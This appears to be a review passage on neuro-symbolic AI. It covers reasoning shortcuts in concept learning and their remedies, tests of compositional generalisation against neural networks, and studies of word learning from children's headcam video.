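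In general, if M combinations lead to the same answer, that answer multiplies the number of possible mappings by M^M. With a third reason to stop, such as an obstacle, seven combinations mean stop, and the number rises to 7^7 = 823,543. A network can also spread its probability over several of these mappings, so the number of wrong solutions is infinite.

### When the answers do fix the concepts

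Adding handwritten digits is the standard example for probabilistic logic systems. Here a system can learn the correct meaning of each digit if one network classifies each image separately and the training data includes every pair of digits. Two images of the digit *a* then have the sum 2*a*. If the network classifies *a* as r(*a*), it must satisfy r(*a*) + r(*a*) = 2*a*, so r(*a*) = *a*. The same argument works for all ten digits, so the individual images don't need labels.

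The argument can fail when some pairs are missing. If a training set contains only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes the ambiguity. The first new example determines the value of 5, which then determines 4 and 3, and the value of 3 determines 2.

Wang and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2023, which Marconato and colleagues explain in their overview. The result requires a shared reader and a rule that gives different answers for (*c*, *c*) and (*d*, *d*) whenever *c* and *d* differ. Addition meets this condition, but "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two bits is 1, does not. Because (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give 0, a network can read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and still always give the right answer.

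The guarantee is weaker for the concepts than for the answers. If a network misreads *a* as *b* with probability p, it misreads both images in a pair of *a*'s that way with probability p², which always makes the answer wrong. An error rate of 1% on such pairs therefore guarantees only that p is at most 10%.

Trained systems do learn the wrong concepts where the rule allows it. In *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xu (2026) trained digit readers on arithmetic tasks, with ten runs per task. In 94 cases, the answer was right but the digits were wrong. All 94 occurred where a product was 0, which reveals one digit but leaves the other undetermined. None occurred at the 48 answers that the theory had predicted would be safe. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 took the role of 0, all the errors occurred at 7 instead.

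### Why right answers do not identify concepts

The 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues turns this kind of counting into a formula:

number of shortcuts = Σ_α [β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data] − 1

Here g is a true combination of concepts, β is the rule that turns a combination into an answer, and α is a mapping from true combinations to reported ones. The bracket is 1 if the mapping gets every answer right and 0 otherwise, and the −1 removes the correct mapping. The formula assumes that each input has definite concepts and each combination of concepts has one answer. Someone can change four parts of the formula, and each is a cause of shortcuts.

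The *knowledge* is the rule β. If the car had to output 2 × Pedestrian + RedLight instead of stop or go, the four situations would have the answers 0, 1, 2 and 3, and only the correct mapping would fit. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. In one of its examples, a system learns four digits from their sums, and 1 and 2 can be swapped without breaking any sum. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that a network can also satisfy a rule by never triggering it. For example, a car whose network never reports a pedestrian always satisfies "If there is a pedestrian, stop".

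The *training data* determines which combinations g the mapping has to get right, as the missing digit pairs showed.

The loss determines which mappings are optimal. In the driving example, all 27 mappings are optimal if the loss rewards only correct answers, but adding a penalty can exclude some of them.

The *family of learnable maps* is the set of mappings α that the network can represent. A network that sees two digit images at once can report them in the wrong order, since the sum stays the same. In the 2023 experiments, the training data included every pair of digits, and the researchers kept only runs with nearly perfect likelihood on the answers. Between 83% and 100% of those runs had learned a shortcut, depending on the system. When the network had to read each image separately, none had. The same restriction would solve the driving example. If the pedestrian detector could see only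 the pedestrian and the light detector only the light, only one of the 27 mappings would remain. But that requires software that can already find pedestrians and lights in the picture.

The overview also includes an impossibility result by Yang and colleagues. If the network can represent any mapping and at least one answer in the data fits more than one combination of concepts, then some network will have zero loss on the answers and an arbitrarily large loss on the concepts, however much data there is. Training won't necessarily find such a network, but a loss on the answers alone doesn't penalize it.

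If the count of shortcuts is zero, a system that fits the answers perfectly must have the right concepts, provided that hedging between concept combinations that give different answers never makes the system more certain of an answer. Probabilistic logic meets this condition, as do some versions of fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth.

### Remedies and their costs

The hardest common test uses only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network can then mistake even digits for odd ones and odd for even and still get the right sums, because 4 + 8 and 3 + 9, for instance, are both 12. Reading each image separately doesn't prevent this.

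Marconato and colleagues tried several remedies in 2023 on three systems: DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss, which penalises a network for outputs that break the rules, and Logic Tensor Networks, which use fuzzy logic. The scores are F1 on the digits, which combines how many of a system's identifications are right with how many digits it finds, from 0 to 100:

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
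|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| use all concepts evenly | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| labels for every 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| labels and even use | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| all three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Without any remedy, the same systems scored between 85 and 99 on the sums.

**Reconstruction** makes the system redraw the image from its concepts. A network that labels both 2 and 5 as "4" can't do this, since "4" would have to produce two different drawings. But a network that swaps digits can, which is why reconstruction fails here. Reconstruction also needs a second network to draw the image and is impractical for street scenes.

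The most obvious remedy is to label the concepts directly. In the worst case, someone has to label every possible combination of concepts, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still get the rest wrong. Marconato and colleagues tested this remedy on real driving images, with 21 concepts and four possible actions. Adding labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered its action score from 71.4 to 68.2. A network trained only on the concept labels had a concept score of 60.3, so 60 is probably close to the limit for that set-up. Some of the labels were poor, especially those for turning left.

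**Training on several tasks at once** shrinks the set of mappings, because a mapping has to satisfy every rule. In an experiment with three pairs of digits, systems that learned only sums scored about 0 on the digits, and systems that learned only products scored between 38 and 78. All three systems scored at least 98 when they learned both.

The choice of tasks and examples matters, however. The overview wrongly states that, for the training set with 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, also training on the products, 20 and 6, leaves only the correct reading. A network that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 still gets both sums and both products right, because neither operation depends on order. Also asking which digit is larger would rule out the swap.

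The Concept Learner has a similar advantage. It answers many kinds of questions about the same scenes, and some of the answers are close to direct labels. For example, the answer to "What is the shape of the red object?" is the name of a concept.

**Prototypes** need far fewer labels. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, give the system one labelled image per concept. The network turns images into vectors, and the prototype is the average vector of a concept's examples. A new image with vector z belongs to concept c with probability

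P(c | z) = exp(−‖z − prototype_c‖²) / Σ_d exp(−‖z − prototype_d‖²)

If an image's squared distance is 1 to the Pedestrian prototype and 3 to the RedLight prototype, and these are the only options, the probability of Pedestrian is 0.88. The rules still train the network, but they can no longer change an image's concept without moving the image away from the prototype it resembles.

On the 16-pair digit test, this raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 4 to 96. An ordinary network trained beforehand on the same labelled images, with over 150 altered copies, reached only 55. On a test with coloured shapes, the score rose from 25 to 94, but the ordinary network reached 91, so most of the gain there came from the labelled images. The score on shapes fell to 65 when one concept had no example and to 42 when two had none.

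Driving pictures remain difficult. With 126 labelled pictures, the score rose from 8 to 16, but results varied by about 15 points between runs. These figures aren't comparable with the 39.4 and 60.5 because the set-up differs from the 2023 one. Prototypes also rely on images of the same concept looking alike, which is less true of "obstacle" than of the digit 7.

*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) combines prototypes with a list of possible solutions. For two digit images that sum to 10, the list runs from (1, 9) to (9, 1). The system weights each candidate by how well it matches the prototypes and trains the network towards the weighted average. If the images look like a 3 and a 7, the pair (3, 7) gets the most weight. On the 16-pair test, the new method read 96% of digits correctly, compared with 27% for an earlier method that searched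 the list without prototypes.

Galván-López and colleagues' other example is a 4 × 4 Sudoku in which the system learns only whether a board is valid. Swapping all the 1s and 2s never changes a board's validity, so the system can't learn which digit is which from validity alone, however many boards it sees. The earlier method judged 76% of boards correctly but read only 32% of the digits correctly. The new method, given one labelled image per digit, read 99% of the digits correctly. An existing prototype method did equally well on this test but took twice as long to train. The researchers have not yet tried their method on driving pictures.

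**Making the system aware of its ambiguity** leaves the shortcuts in place but flags the concepts they affect. When several combinations of concepts fit the data equally well, the system should divide probability evenly among them, as *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) puts it. Many systems can't do this because they estimate each concept's probability independently. Suppose a system can't tell whether a picture shows only a pedestrian or only a red light. If it independently gives each a probability of 0.5, it also gives a probability of 0.25 to neither being there, and so to driving on.

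The overview by Marconato and colleagues describes a method called bears that avoids this by training five to ten networks and rewarding them for finding different solutions. One network may label pedestrians as red lights while another labels red lights as pedestrians. The networks' average is then uncertain about both concepts but certain about green lights, on which they all agree. A newer method, NeSyDM, trains a single network that fills in the concepts step by step, so that each can depend on the others. Both methods need more computation than an ordinary system, but they help people see which concepts are worth labelling.

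### Whether explicit structure makes meanings readable

Marconato and Teso (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, argue against the common expectation that a neuro-symbolic system is interpretable because its concepts have names and obey known rules. The car in the example would give a red light as its reason for stopping when there was only a pedestrian. Formal checks fail in the same way. An engineer could validly prove that the car always stops when Pedestrian is true, but in the shortcut system Pedestrian is never true. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) concludes that the promise of concepts that people can reuse, verify and explain "fails systematically" when systems learn from task answers alone.

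Renaming the concepts after training helps if the network has only shuffled the digits, because a few labelled images are enough to find out that its "8" means 4. But renaming cannot separate two digits that the network has merged into one concept.

Marconato and colleagues still defend the approach. Shortcuts don't reduce accuracy on familiar data, and systems that apply their rules when they answer still comply with them, which is enough for some users. Before anyone trains a network, a program called countrss can also use the rules and a description of the training data to estimate how many shortcuts a task allows, although it assumes that the network processes objects separately.

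Explicit structure also gives people something definite to test. The engineer can show the car a hundred pictures of pedestrians and count how often Pedestrian is true. In an ordinary network, someone would first have to find the internal state that stands for pedestrians, if there is one. But the engineer still has to run the test, which needs labelled pictures.

Systems that take their concepts from a pretrained vision-language model don't have to infer what "pedestrian" means from "stop" and "go" labels. The overview suggests that matching huge numbers of captions to pictures has probably taught such models to separate basic colours and shapes, much as training with concept labels and multiple tasks would. It also cites evidence that these models still misidentify some basic visual concepts, and that language models that write both the concepts and the program can get high accuracy with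 poorly grounded symbols.

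## Tests of whether explicit structure helps systems learn and recombine concepts

Researchers who build explicit structure into a learning system usually expect the system to need fewer examples, because operations such as counting are already built in, and to handle new combinations of familiar parts, an ability called compositional generalisation. Experiments test this by training a structured system and an ordinary neural network on the same data and comparing their answers. The structured systems have mostly done better. It is less clear how much structure helps in general, because the designers of these systems often knew in advance which operations the test questions would require.

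### Learning from fewer examples

The best-known result comes from the Concept Learner, which was tested on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes and questions with 70,000 training images. Mao and colleagues compared it with other systems when trained on all of these images and when trained on a tenth of them. One of the other systems, MAC, is a neural network that attends to different parts of the picture over several steps. Another, TbD, follows an explicit program but uses neural modules to carry out the operations, and its parser learned from 700,000 questions labelled with the correct programs.

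| | All training images | A tenth of them |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Learner | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| TbD | 99.1% | 54.2% |
| MAC | 98.9% | 67.3% |
| MAC with object outlines | 98.7% | 68.4% |
| MAC with a list of object features | 79.5% | 51.2% |

With all the data, the three systems are level. With a tenth of it, the Concept Learner leads its best rival by 30 points. (A 2025 overview by Mao and colleagues puts the lead at 14%, which doesn't fit these figures.)

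Mao and colleagues credit the Concept Learner's success to the division of labour, in which the operations are fixed code and the examples only have to teach the concepts and the parser. The last two rows of the table address whether it did well merely because a detector had already found the objects for it. Giving MAC the same kind of help made little difference or made it worse. This is a weak control, though, since MAC's design may suit whole pictures better than lists of objects.

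A more serious objection is that CLEVR's makers generated its questions from hidden programs, and the Concept Learner's 13 built-in operations cover what those programs do. Its parser therefore only had to recover the program behind each question, which it did more than 99.9% of the time, whereas MAC had to learn from examples how to count.

*BabyDS* (Ashrafzadeh, Hough and Eshghi, 2026) tested a grammar instead of a set of operations. An agent in a simple grid world receives instructions such as "put a yellow ball next to the blue key". Each training example pairs an instruction with a logical description of the change it asks for. The grammar, Dynamic Syntax, builds up a sentence's meaning word by word, and the system learns what each word contributes. The comparison model was an LSTM with about a million parameters, an older type of network that also reads one word at a time.

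Both systems started with instructions about one object, such as "open the green door", and then moved on to instructions about two. The grammar learner needed 78 examples, only one of which mentioned two objects, to produce exactly the right meaning for 98% of new two-object instructions. The LSTM needed 1,427, although it received them in batches of 150, so the true number could be somewhat lower. By then the LSTM's accuracy on one-object instructions had also fallen to 22%, compared with 96% for the grammar learner.

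One example was enough because, after the first stage, the system knew every word in the sentence above except the verb, which the researchers had merged into the single token "putnextto". It therefore had only one hypothesis to search, compared with 128 for a seven-word sentence of unknown words.

The 98% also depends on generous scoring, because the grammar learner keeps its three most probable readings of each sentence while the LSTM produces only one. With a single reading, the grammar learner scored 71%, after an average of 3.4 two-object examples. In a separate trial on 50 missions with simple instructions, the single-reading version completed 82% and the LSTM 94%. But with two objects, the single-reading version completed 100% and the LSTM 90%.

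Ashrafzadeh and colleagues state that Dynamic Syntax has composition built in, and that they wrote the link between the grid and the logical symbols by hand. They didn't include a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, because earlier studies had found that such models needed too much data. That reason would not hold for a pretrained model. GPT-3 could write short programs after seeing a few examples, so a current model should easily be able to translate "put a yellow ball next to the blue key" into logic. Whether such a model would count as data-efficient depends on whether one includes the billions of sentences used to pretrain it.

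Logic can also reduce the number of examples a system needs by letting it learn more from each one. In *Learning Neuro-symbolic Dialogue Strategies for Interactive Symbol Grounding*, Rubavicius, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy consider a teacher who points at some fruit and says "Here is every rambutan". A learner that uses the meaning of "every" can conclude that those fruit are rambutans and that nothing else in view is one, while a learner that treats "every" like "a" gets only the positive examples. Word classifiers had to be trained on guessed negative examples.

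Rubavicius and colleagues compared a learner that used the logic of "both", "every" and similar words with four reduced versions. A teacher gave instructions about pictures of coloured shapes, such as "show me the two cyan pentagons". The learner, which started out knowing no colour or shape words, could either point or first ask a question. Each question reduced its reward a little, and a wrong answer reduced it more. The full learner picked out the right objects more accurately than each of the reduced versions (p < 0.05 in each comparison) and earned higher rewards (p < 0.01). In a test with new colours and shapes, it asked 174 questions, while the version that treated words like "both" and "every" as "a" asked 238.

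To find the cyan pentagons, the reduced version asked to see *a* cyan object, saw one, and then pointed to a cyan pentagon and a grey pentagon. The full learner asked to see *every* cyan pentagon and answered correctly.

A version that used the logic only to choose its questions asked even fewer questions (165), but it was worse at picking out the right objects because it didn't draw the extra conclusions from the answers. So the benefit comes from drawing those conclusions as well as from asking good questions. But all the competitors were cut-down copies of the same system, and the world had only seven colours and seven shapes. The study shows that this design works better with logic than without it, but not how it would compare with a large neural network.

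### Recombining familiar parts

Mao and colleagues also tested whether the Concept Learner could generalize beyond its training. They trained it on short questions about scenes with fewer than six objects, then tested it with more objects, longer questions or both. They added IEP, which assembles a network out of modules for each question, to the comparison.

| | As in training | Longer questions | More objects | Both |
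|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Learner | 98.9% | 98.9% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| TbD | 98.8% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 91.9% |
| IEP | 96.1% | 92.1% | 91.5% | 90.9% |
| MAC | 97.3% | not tested | 92.9% | not tested |

The Concept Learner's scores hardly change on scenes with more objects or on longer questions. It can handle more objects because its Count operation adds up one score per object, which works the same way for ten objects as for three. The result for longer questions is weaker evidence than it seems, because the parsers of all the program-based systems had already trained on the full range of questions, so only the concepts and operations were tested on anything new. The researchers also left out questions that required counting more than six objects, which favoured the rival systems because they couldn't count that high.

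In another test, the Concept Learner trained on the scenes described earlier, in which colour indicated shape, and was then tested on scenes with the colours of the cubes and cylinders swapped. With its attribute networks frozen, it scored 98.9% on the swapped scenes. In a further test, it trained on scenes without purple objects and then learned the colour from 100 pictures. It correctly answered 93.9% of questions about scenes with purple objects. IEP and TbD also learned purple, and the Concept Learner had a modest lead over them of 4.6 and 6.1 points respectively.

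Conversation adds another kind of recombination, because a question such as "What is its colour?" makes sense only in light of what came before. Verheyen, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-symbolic procedural semantics for explainable visual dialogue*, gave a neuro-symbolic system a memory that records the objects mentioned so far and what the speakers have said about them. The system's operations can search this memory as well as the picture. On MNIST Dialog, which asks about grids of handwritten digits, the system answered 99.8% of questions correctly. On the harder CLEVR-Dialog, where a question can refer back to any earlier turn, it answered 99.2% correctly, or 99.0% when it was not allowed to guess after a program failed.

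Older neural systems did much worse on CLEVR-Dialog, where one that scored 99.3% on MNIST Dialog scored only 68.0%. But a version of MAC adapted to dialogue reached 98.3%, so Verheyen and colleagues' system leads the best purely neural one by about one point. Its grammar and operations were also complete before any learning began, so it only had to learn to recognise simple shapes, colours and positions. Given perfect descriptions of the scenes instead of images, the grammar and operations answered 99.99% of the questions correctly. The few errors came from questions about the object "in the middle" of an even number of objects, which people can't answer either.

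The system's stronger advantage is that its mistakes are easy to find. In one example, it counted two brown objects instead of one, and the record of its steps shows that it had misclassified another object as brown. Because counting and naming use the same classifiers, it would also have called that object brown if asked. In 55% of its errors on CLEVR-Dialog, the program failed to run to the end, so the system could flag the answer as doubtful. An ordinary network always produces an answer, and its confidence is often a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

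### Does recombination follow from grounding?

In all these systems, people wrote the rules for combining concepts. Researchers often assume that once a system has tied its symbols to the right things, it will automatically be able to combine them. Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, tried to test this by training the two abilities separately and together on pictures of number puzzles.

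Their main system is a Logic Tensor Network, the fuzzy-logic design mentioned earlier. A vision network first guesses the digit in each cell. The system then revises the guesses step by step so that they fit the rules better, and training scores every step. For comparison, a "grounding-only" version had to get from the picture to the finished solution in a single step. Both reached about 95% accuracy on the digits they had trained on. Shahid and Rothe then gave them three kinds of new puzzle:

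| Trained on | Tested on | Grounding only | Grounding and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| puzzles whose clues use some of the digits | clues that use the other digits | 4 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| Sudoku | KenKen, which adds arithmetic rules | 22% | 52% |
| easier puzzles | puzzles that need long chains of deduction | 4% | 36% |

In the first row of the table, both systems had close to zero accuracy at naming the new digits, yet the full system solved most of the puzzles. Sudoku only requires the digits in a row, column or block to differ. The network gave an unfamiliar 7 and an unfamiliar 8 clearly different internal vectors, and the system could apply the "all different" rule to those vectors, which is composition without reference in the terms used earlier.

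Shahid and Rothe conclude that grounding is necessary but not sufficient for recombination. The evidence that it is not sufficient is fairly good, but the grounding-only version lacked both the training signal for reasoning and the step-by-step procedure, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

The evidence that grounding is necessary is weaker. It comes from another version of the system, which received the correct symbols instead of pictures and trained only on reasoning. On average, this version solved about eight fewer puzzles out of 50 than the full system, and it scored 0.45 instead of 0.76 on keeping to the rules. But it lacked only practice with uncertain symbols, since the researchers had supplied grounded ones, and Shahid and Rothe suggest that this practice made the full system more robust. Even the full system failed on about half of the KenKen puzzles and nearly two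 thirds of the hard ones, although it had explicit rules in each case.

### When people write the questions

CLEVR-Humans keeps CLEVR's scenes but replaces the generated questions with ones people wrote. Kamali and Kordjamshidi used it to compare their system, NePTune, with LEFT and NeSyCoCo, two trained systems in the Concept Learner's tradition. NePTune recognises concepts using InternVL2.5, an open vision-language model with about 8 billion parameters.

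| | CLEVR | CLEVR-Humans |
|---|---|---|
| NeSyCoCo | 99.7% | 56.1% |
| LEFT | 99.5% | 56.7% |
| InternVL2.5 alone | 90.3% | 86.0% |
| NePTune | 92.7% | 87.7% |

The trained systems lose more than 40 points on scenes of the same kind, so most of the loss must come from the language. Part of it comes from translating the human questions into programs. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, wrote these programs in the systems' special-purpose formal languages, only 64% of those for LEFT and 70% of those for NeSyCoCo ran. For NePTune, which uses ordinary Python, 97% ran.

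Kamali and Kordjamshidi also rebuilt their system in stages. A purely logical program with trained concepts scored 56.1%. Taking the concepts from the vision-language model instead raised the score to 68.5%, and adding Python's loops and conditions raised it to 87.7%. The larger gain came from a richer way to combine concepts, which is good evidence that structure matters, but also for the objection that a small, hand-picked set of operations fits the test it was written for and little else.

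Results on natural photographs were similar. When Mao and colleagues moved the Concept Learner from CLEVR to everyday pictures with questions written by people, it did only about as well as the neural networks they compared it with.

### Networks that learn to recombine

The table also shows how much ordinary networks have improved. Neither InternVL2.5 nor Qwen2-VL, a similar model that scored 93.6%, had special training on CLEVR. People score 92.6%. Kamali and Kordjamshidi caution that such models' training data may include popular tests, so the scores could be somewhat inflated. Even so, the 54% and 67% that TbD and MAC scored with little data are not evidence of what neural networks can do today.

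The argument that neural networks cannot recombine parts systematically goes back to the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn in 1988. Someone who can think that Mary loves John can also think that John loves Mary, and they held that nothing built into networks guaranteed this ability. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni supported the argument with experiments on SCAN, a set of simple commands. Networks that had learned the commands often failed on new combinations of them.

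Five years later, Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, changed a network's training but not its design. They trained a standard Transformer on a long series of small puzzles, each with its own invented words. The network had to learn the words' meanings from a few examples and then interpret new combinations of them. The meanings changed from one puzzle to the next, so memorising them did not help. After this training, the network handled new combinations about as well as people who took the same kind of test, and it made some of the same mistakes.

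The network had no built-in symbols or rules, but Lake and Baroni generated its training puzzles from small grammars, so explicit structure was still present in the training data. The network learned only the kind of recombination it had practised, and it failed when a test required longer outputs or new sentence structures.

In the 2025 position paper *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt and colleagues argued that the result depends on a very narrow definition of the task, and that networks still do not recombine concepts as people do. Four of them also worked on Vision-Language Programs, a neuro-symbolic method. Language models may get similar practice without anyone designing it, since ordinary text often introduces a term and then uses it in new sentences.

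### Programs on top of vision-language models

A vision-language model that can already answer most questions about a scene may still gain from a program that breaks each question into parts. On CLEVR, NePTune with InternVL2.5 scores 2.4 points higher overall than InternVL2.5 alone. It scores 87.1% against 74.6% on counting questions, but 6.7 points lower on questions that compare two objects, such as whether they have the same colour. With Qwen2-VL as the underlying model, adding programs lowered the CLEVR score from 93.6% to 82.6%. Qwen2-VL was worse than InternVL2.5 at the small yes-or-no questions the programs rely on, so breaking up the question led to more errors.

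The largest gain came on a test in which the system has to find the person or thing that a phrase describes in pictures from a video game. InternVL2.5 alone scored 7.0% and NePTune 69.7%. InternVL2.5 gets 76% on photographs, so its low score here probably reflects trouble with reporting an object's position in unfamiliar images more than a failure to understand the phrase. NePTune avoids this trouble because a separate detector proposes the positions. NePTune also learns faster. After training on 1,000 examples from the game, a smaller InternVL2.5 reached 32.6% on its own and 69.9% as part of NePTune.

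Earlier program-writing systems can learn from answers too, if someone removes the hard decisions along the way. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs*, did this for Gupta and Kembhavi's system. Instead of committing to the detector's best guess, their version considers every candidate region and weights the answer for each by the probability that it is the right region:

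P(answer) = Σ_k P(answer | region k) × P(region k)

Gradients can pass through this sum, so training on correct final answers can improve both the detector and the model that answers questions about the region. With the same vision model throughout, training raised accuracy from 51.0% to 54.7% on GQA, a test with questions about everyday photographs, and from 73.6% to 81.2% on NLVRv2, where the system judges whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that such systems still trail purely neural models. Training on answers alone can also allow the reasoning shortcuts described earlier, which these scores would not detect.

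Wüst and colleagues tested Vision-Language Programs, their method of searching for rules, on tasks where guessing scores 50%. They used five smaller open models and GPT-5, the newest model in these comparisons, which OpenAI released in 2025. Adding the search raised the smaller models' average scores by 5.5 to 13.5 points. The largest gains came on CLEVR-Hans3, a set of synthetic scenes with complicated rules, where the models alone did no better than chance and the programs reached 66% to 86%.

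Two of the five models did worse with programs on one set of real photographs, in which Wüst and colleagues found many wrongly labelled pictures. A program that must fit every example will also fit the mistakes, while a loosely worded rule from a vision-language model need not.

With GPT-5 the gains were smaller:

| | COCOLogic (photographs) | CLEVR-Hans3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 78.5% | 65.0% |
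| GPT-5 without it, plus programs | 81.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5 with brief reasoning, plus programs | 84.3% | 70.0% |

Each figure comes from a single run, on ten tasks for COCOLogic and three for CLEVR-Hans3, so differences of three points could be due to chance. The reduction in computation is much clearer. On the photographs, GPT-5 used about 116,000 tokens with extended reasoning and 17,000 with programs. Much stronger models have appeared since, and if the pattern holds, programs will improve their accuracy less than they improved that of the small open models.

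Programs also let people correct a system by hand. Wüst and colleagues noticed that one InternVL3 model rarely mentioned the size of objects, although the rules in CLEVR-Hans3 depended on it. They added a function for judging an object's size relative to the others, and accuracy rose from about 74% to 96%. For another model, they removed "red" and "gold" from the list of properties because its programs relied on these colours by accident, and accuracy rose by 13 points. Both corrections worked because the researchers could read the programs and already knew which properties mattered.

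## Small models trained with and without perception

When a large vision-language model uses the word "cup" correctly, researchers cannot easily tell whether it learned the word from pictures or from the billions of sentences in its training text. Small models trained from scratch avoid this problem because researchers choose all their training data. Researchers can also train a second copy that differs in one respect, such as having its pictures paired with the wrong sentences, and attribute any difference in results to that change.

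### Learning words from a child's camera

A child who hears "ball" could take the word to mean the toy, its colour or the act of throwing it. Some psychologists think children only need to track which words and things tend to occur together. Others think children also need built-in expectations, for example that different words have different meanings. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested how much can be learned from tracking co-occurrence alone. It used recordings from a head-mounted camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video covered about 1% of the child's waking hours and yielded 600,000 frames paired with 37,500 transcribed utterances.

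Their model is a small model similar to CLIP and trains with the same InfoNCE loss, but its text side averages the vectors of the words in an utterance. The image network had trained only on this child's video, so neither part of the model had learned from other data.

The test copies one that psychologists use with infants, in which a researcher says a word and watches which picture the infant looks at. The model receives a word and four pictures and picks the picture whose vector has the highest cosine with the word's vector. Guessing scores 25%. The pictures were frames from the child's own video, covering 22 concepts such as "ball", "crib" and "stairs":

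| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| trained on the child's video and speech | 61.6% |
| the same, with utterances shuffled among the frames | 26.7% |
| the same, with an untrained image network | 38.0% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million web pairs | 66.7% |
| a classifier trained on labelled frames | 81.6% |

The key comparison is with the shuffled version, which trained on the same frames and utterances but without the information about which went together. It scored at about chance, so the full model must have learned its words from the co-occurrence of speech and images. This is clean evidence that pairing words with perception can teach a model what common nouns refer to.

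The small gap to CLIP is less impressive because these frames came from the child's own surroundings. When Vong and colleagues also tested 64 concepts with photographs of single objects on a white background, their model scored 34.7% and CLIP 99.4%. The model scored above 50% on only 16 of the 64 concepts, so much of what it had learned was specific to one family's belongings.

Learning from natural speech is also inefficient. The researchers trained classifiers on fewer and fewer labelled frames until the scores were close to the model's, and estimated that one labelled example is worth at least seven natural ones. Some natural examples are misleading. The child's family mostly said "hand" while he was playing with sand, so the model associated "hand" with sand too. The contrastive loss doesn't prevent this, because sand was in view when people said the word.

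The model had some advantages over a child, such as written words with clear boundaries and repeated passes through the same recordings. It also benefited from the child's choices of where to look and what to pick up.

### Differences between children

The first study used recordings from one child, S, which might have been unusually easy to learn from. Vong and Lake therefore trained separate models for each of three children, S, A and Y, using about 500 hours of video in total. Speech recognition software transcribed 266,000 utterances, about seven times as many as people had transcribed by hand.

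The software's mistakes did little harm. A model trained on automatic transcripts of the videos from the first study scored 56.9%, although it also had a different image network. Training on all the video of S, about 3.5 times as much data, raised the score only to 63.2%, so more recordings of the same home seem to add little. The test itself may also limit the scores, since CLIP does only slightly better.

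To compare the children, Vong and Lake chose 41 concepts that all three had encountered and made a four-picture test from each child's own video:

| Child | Hours of video | Well-matched pairs in training | Own video | Objects on a white background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 221 | 9,320 (7.6%) | 51% | 36–37% |
| Y | 137 | 3,514 (4.9%) | 49% | 28% |
| A | 141 | 3,223 (4.4%) | 43% | 30% |

Every model beat chance. Models trained on one child's data also beat chance on the other two children's video, though they scored lower than on the first child's. Using a small Transformer for the text side, or also training the text side to predict the next word, did not consistently improve scores on this test.

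Vong and Lake think the differences between children come from how often people talked about what was in view. The recordings of A often caught both parents discussing something else, while those of S mostly showed one parent playing with him. They counted a frame and an utterance as well matched if CLIP gave the pair a cosine above 0.24, and conclude that the number of such pairs matters more than the average match. The explanation is plausible, but three children are too few to establish it. Y had only 291 more well-matched pairs than A, yet the model trained on Y scored six points higher on its own child's video and two points lower on the new objects. Some frames in the test for S also came from videos the model had trained on.

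These tests cover only concrete nouns. Vong and Lake explain that verbs are harder to test with still frames. Parents often describe what a child is doing as it happens, so "run" and "jump" are mostly paired with blurred pictures, and a model could learn that "run" means blur.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 325 hours of speech from the families of 19 children between 5 and 36 months old in *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*. For each utterance, they took the highest CLIP score among the frames recorded while the person was speaking. They first checked the scores against human judgement by asking 80 people to match utterances with frames. People matched a pair correctly more often when CLIP gave it a higher score.

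On average, 12.64% of utterances were well matched by the same 0.24 standard, with the share close to 8% in some families and 16% in others. Much of the remaining speech was between adults, or about things that weren't there, such as the cows a family would see on a trip to Ohio. The average is higher than in Vong and Lake's data, probably in part because Tan and colleagues counted each utterance's best frame and used a camera with a wider view.

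Their estimate is rough because it misses some matches and includes some false ones. It misses objects that come into view a second after someone names them, and objects outside the centre of the frame, since CLIP processes only the centre. One false match was a question about fetching a fork in a kitchen where no fork was visible. Because CLIP is poor at relations and negation, "well matched" mostly means that the right kind of object is in view.

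### Finding the objects first

If the ball often appears a moment after someone says "ball", or fills only a corner of the frame, then pairing each utterance with one whole frame wastes much of the evidence. Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026), in *Objects Before Words*, add a step that looks for objects. Their system, BabyMind, works on several frames from around the time of each utterance:

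1. A segmentation program outlines the separate things in each frame.
2. The system links similar outlines across frames, so that a ball rolling past counts as one object.
3. The loss rewards a match between the utterance and any one of these objects. The system can also treat the utterance as referring to nothing in view.
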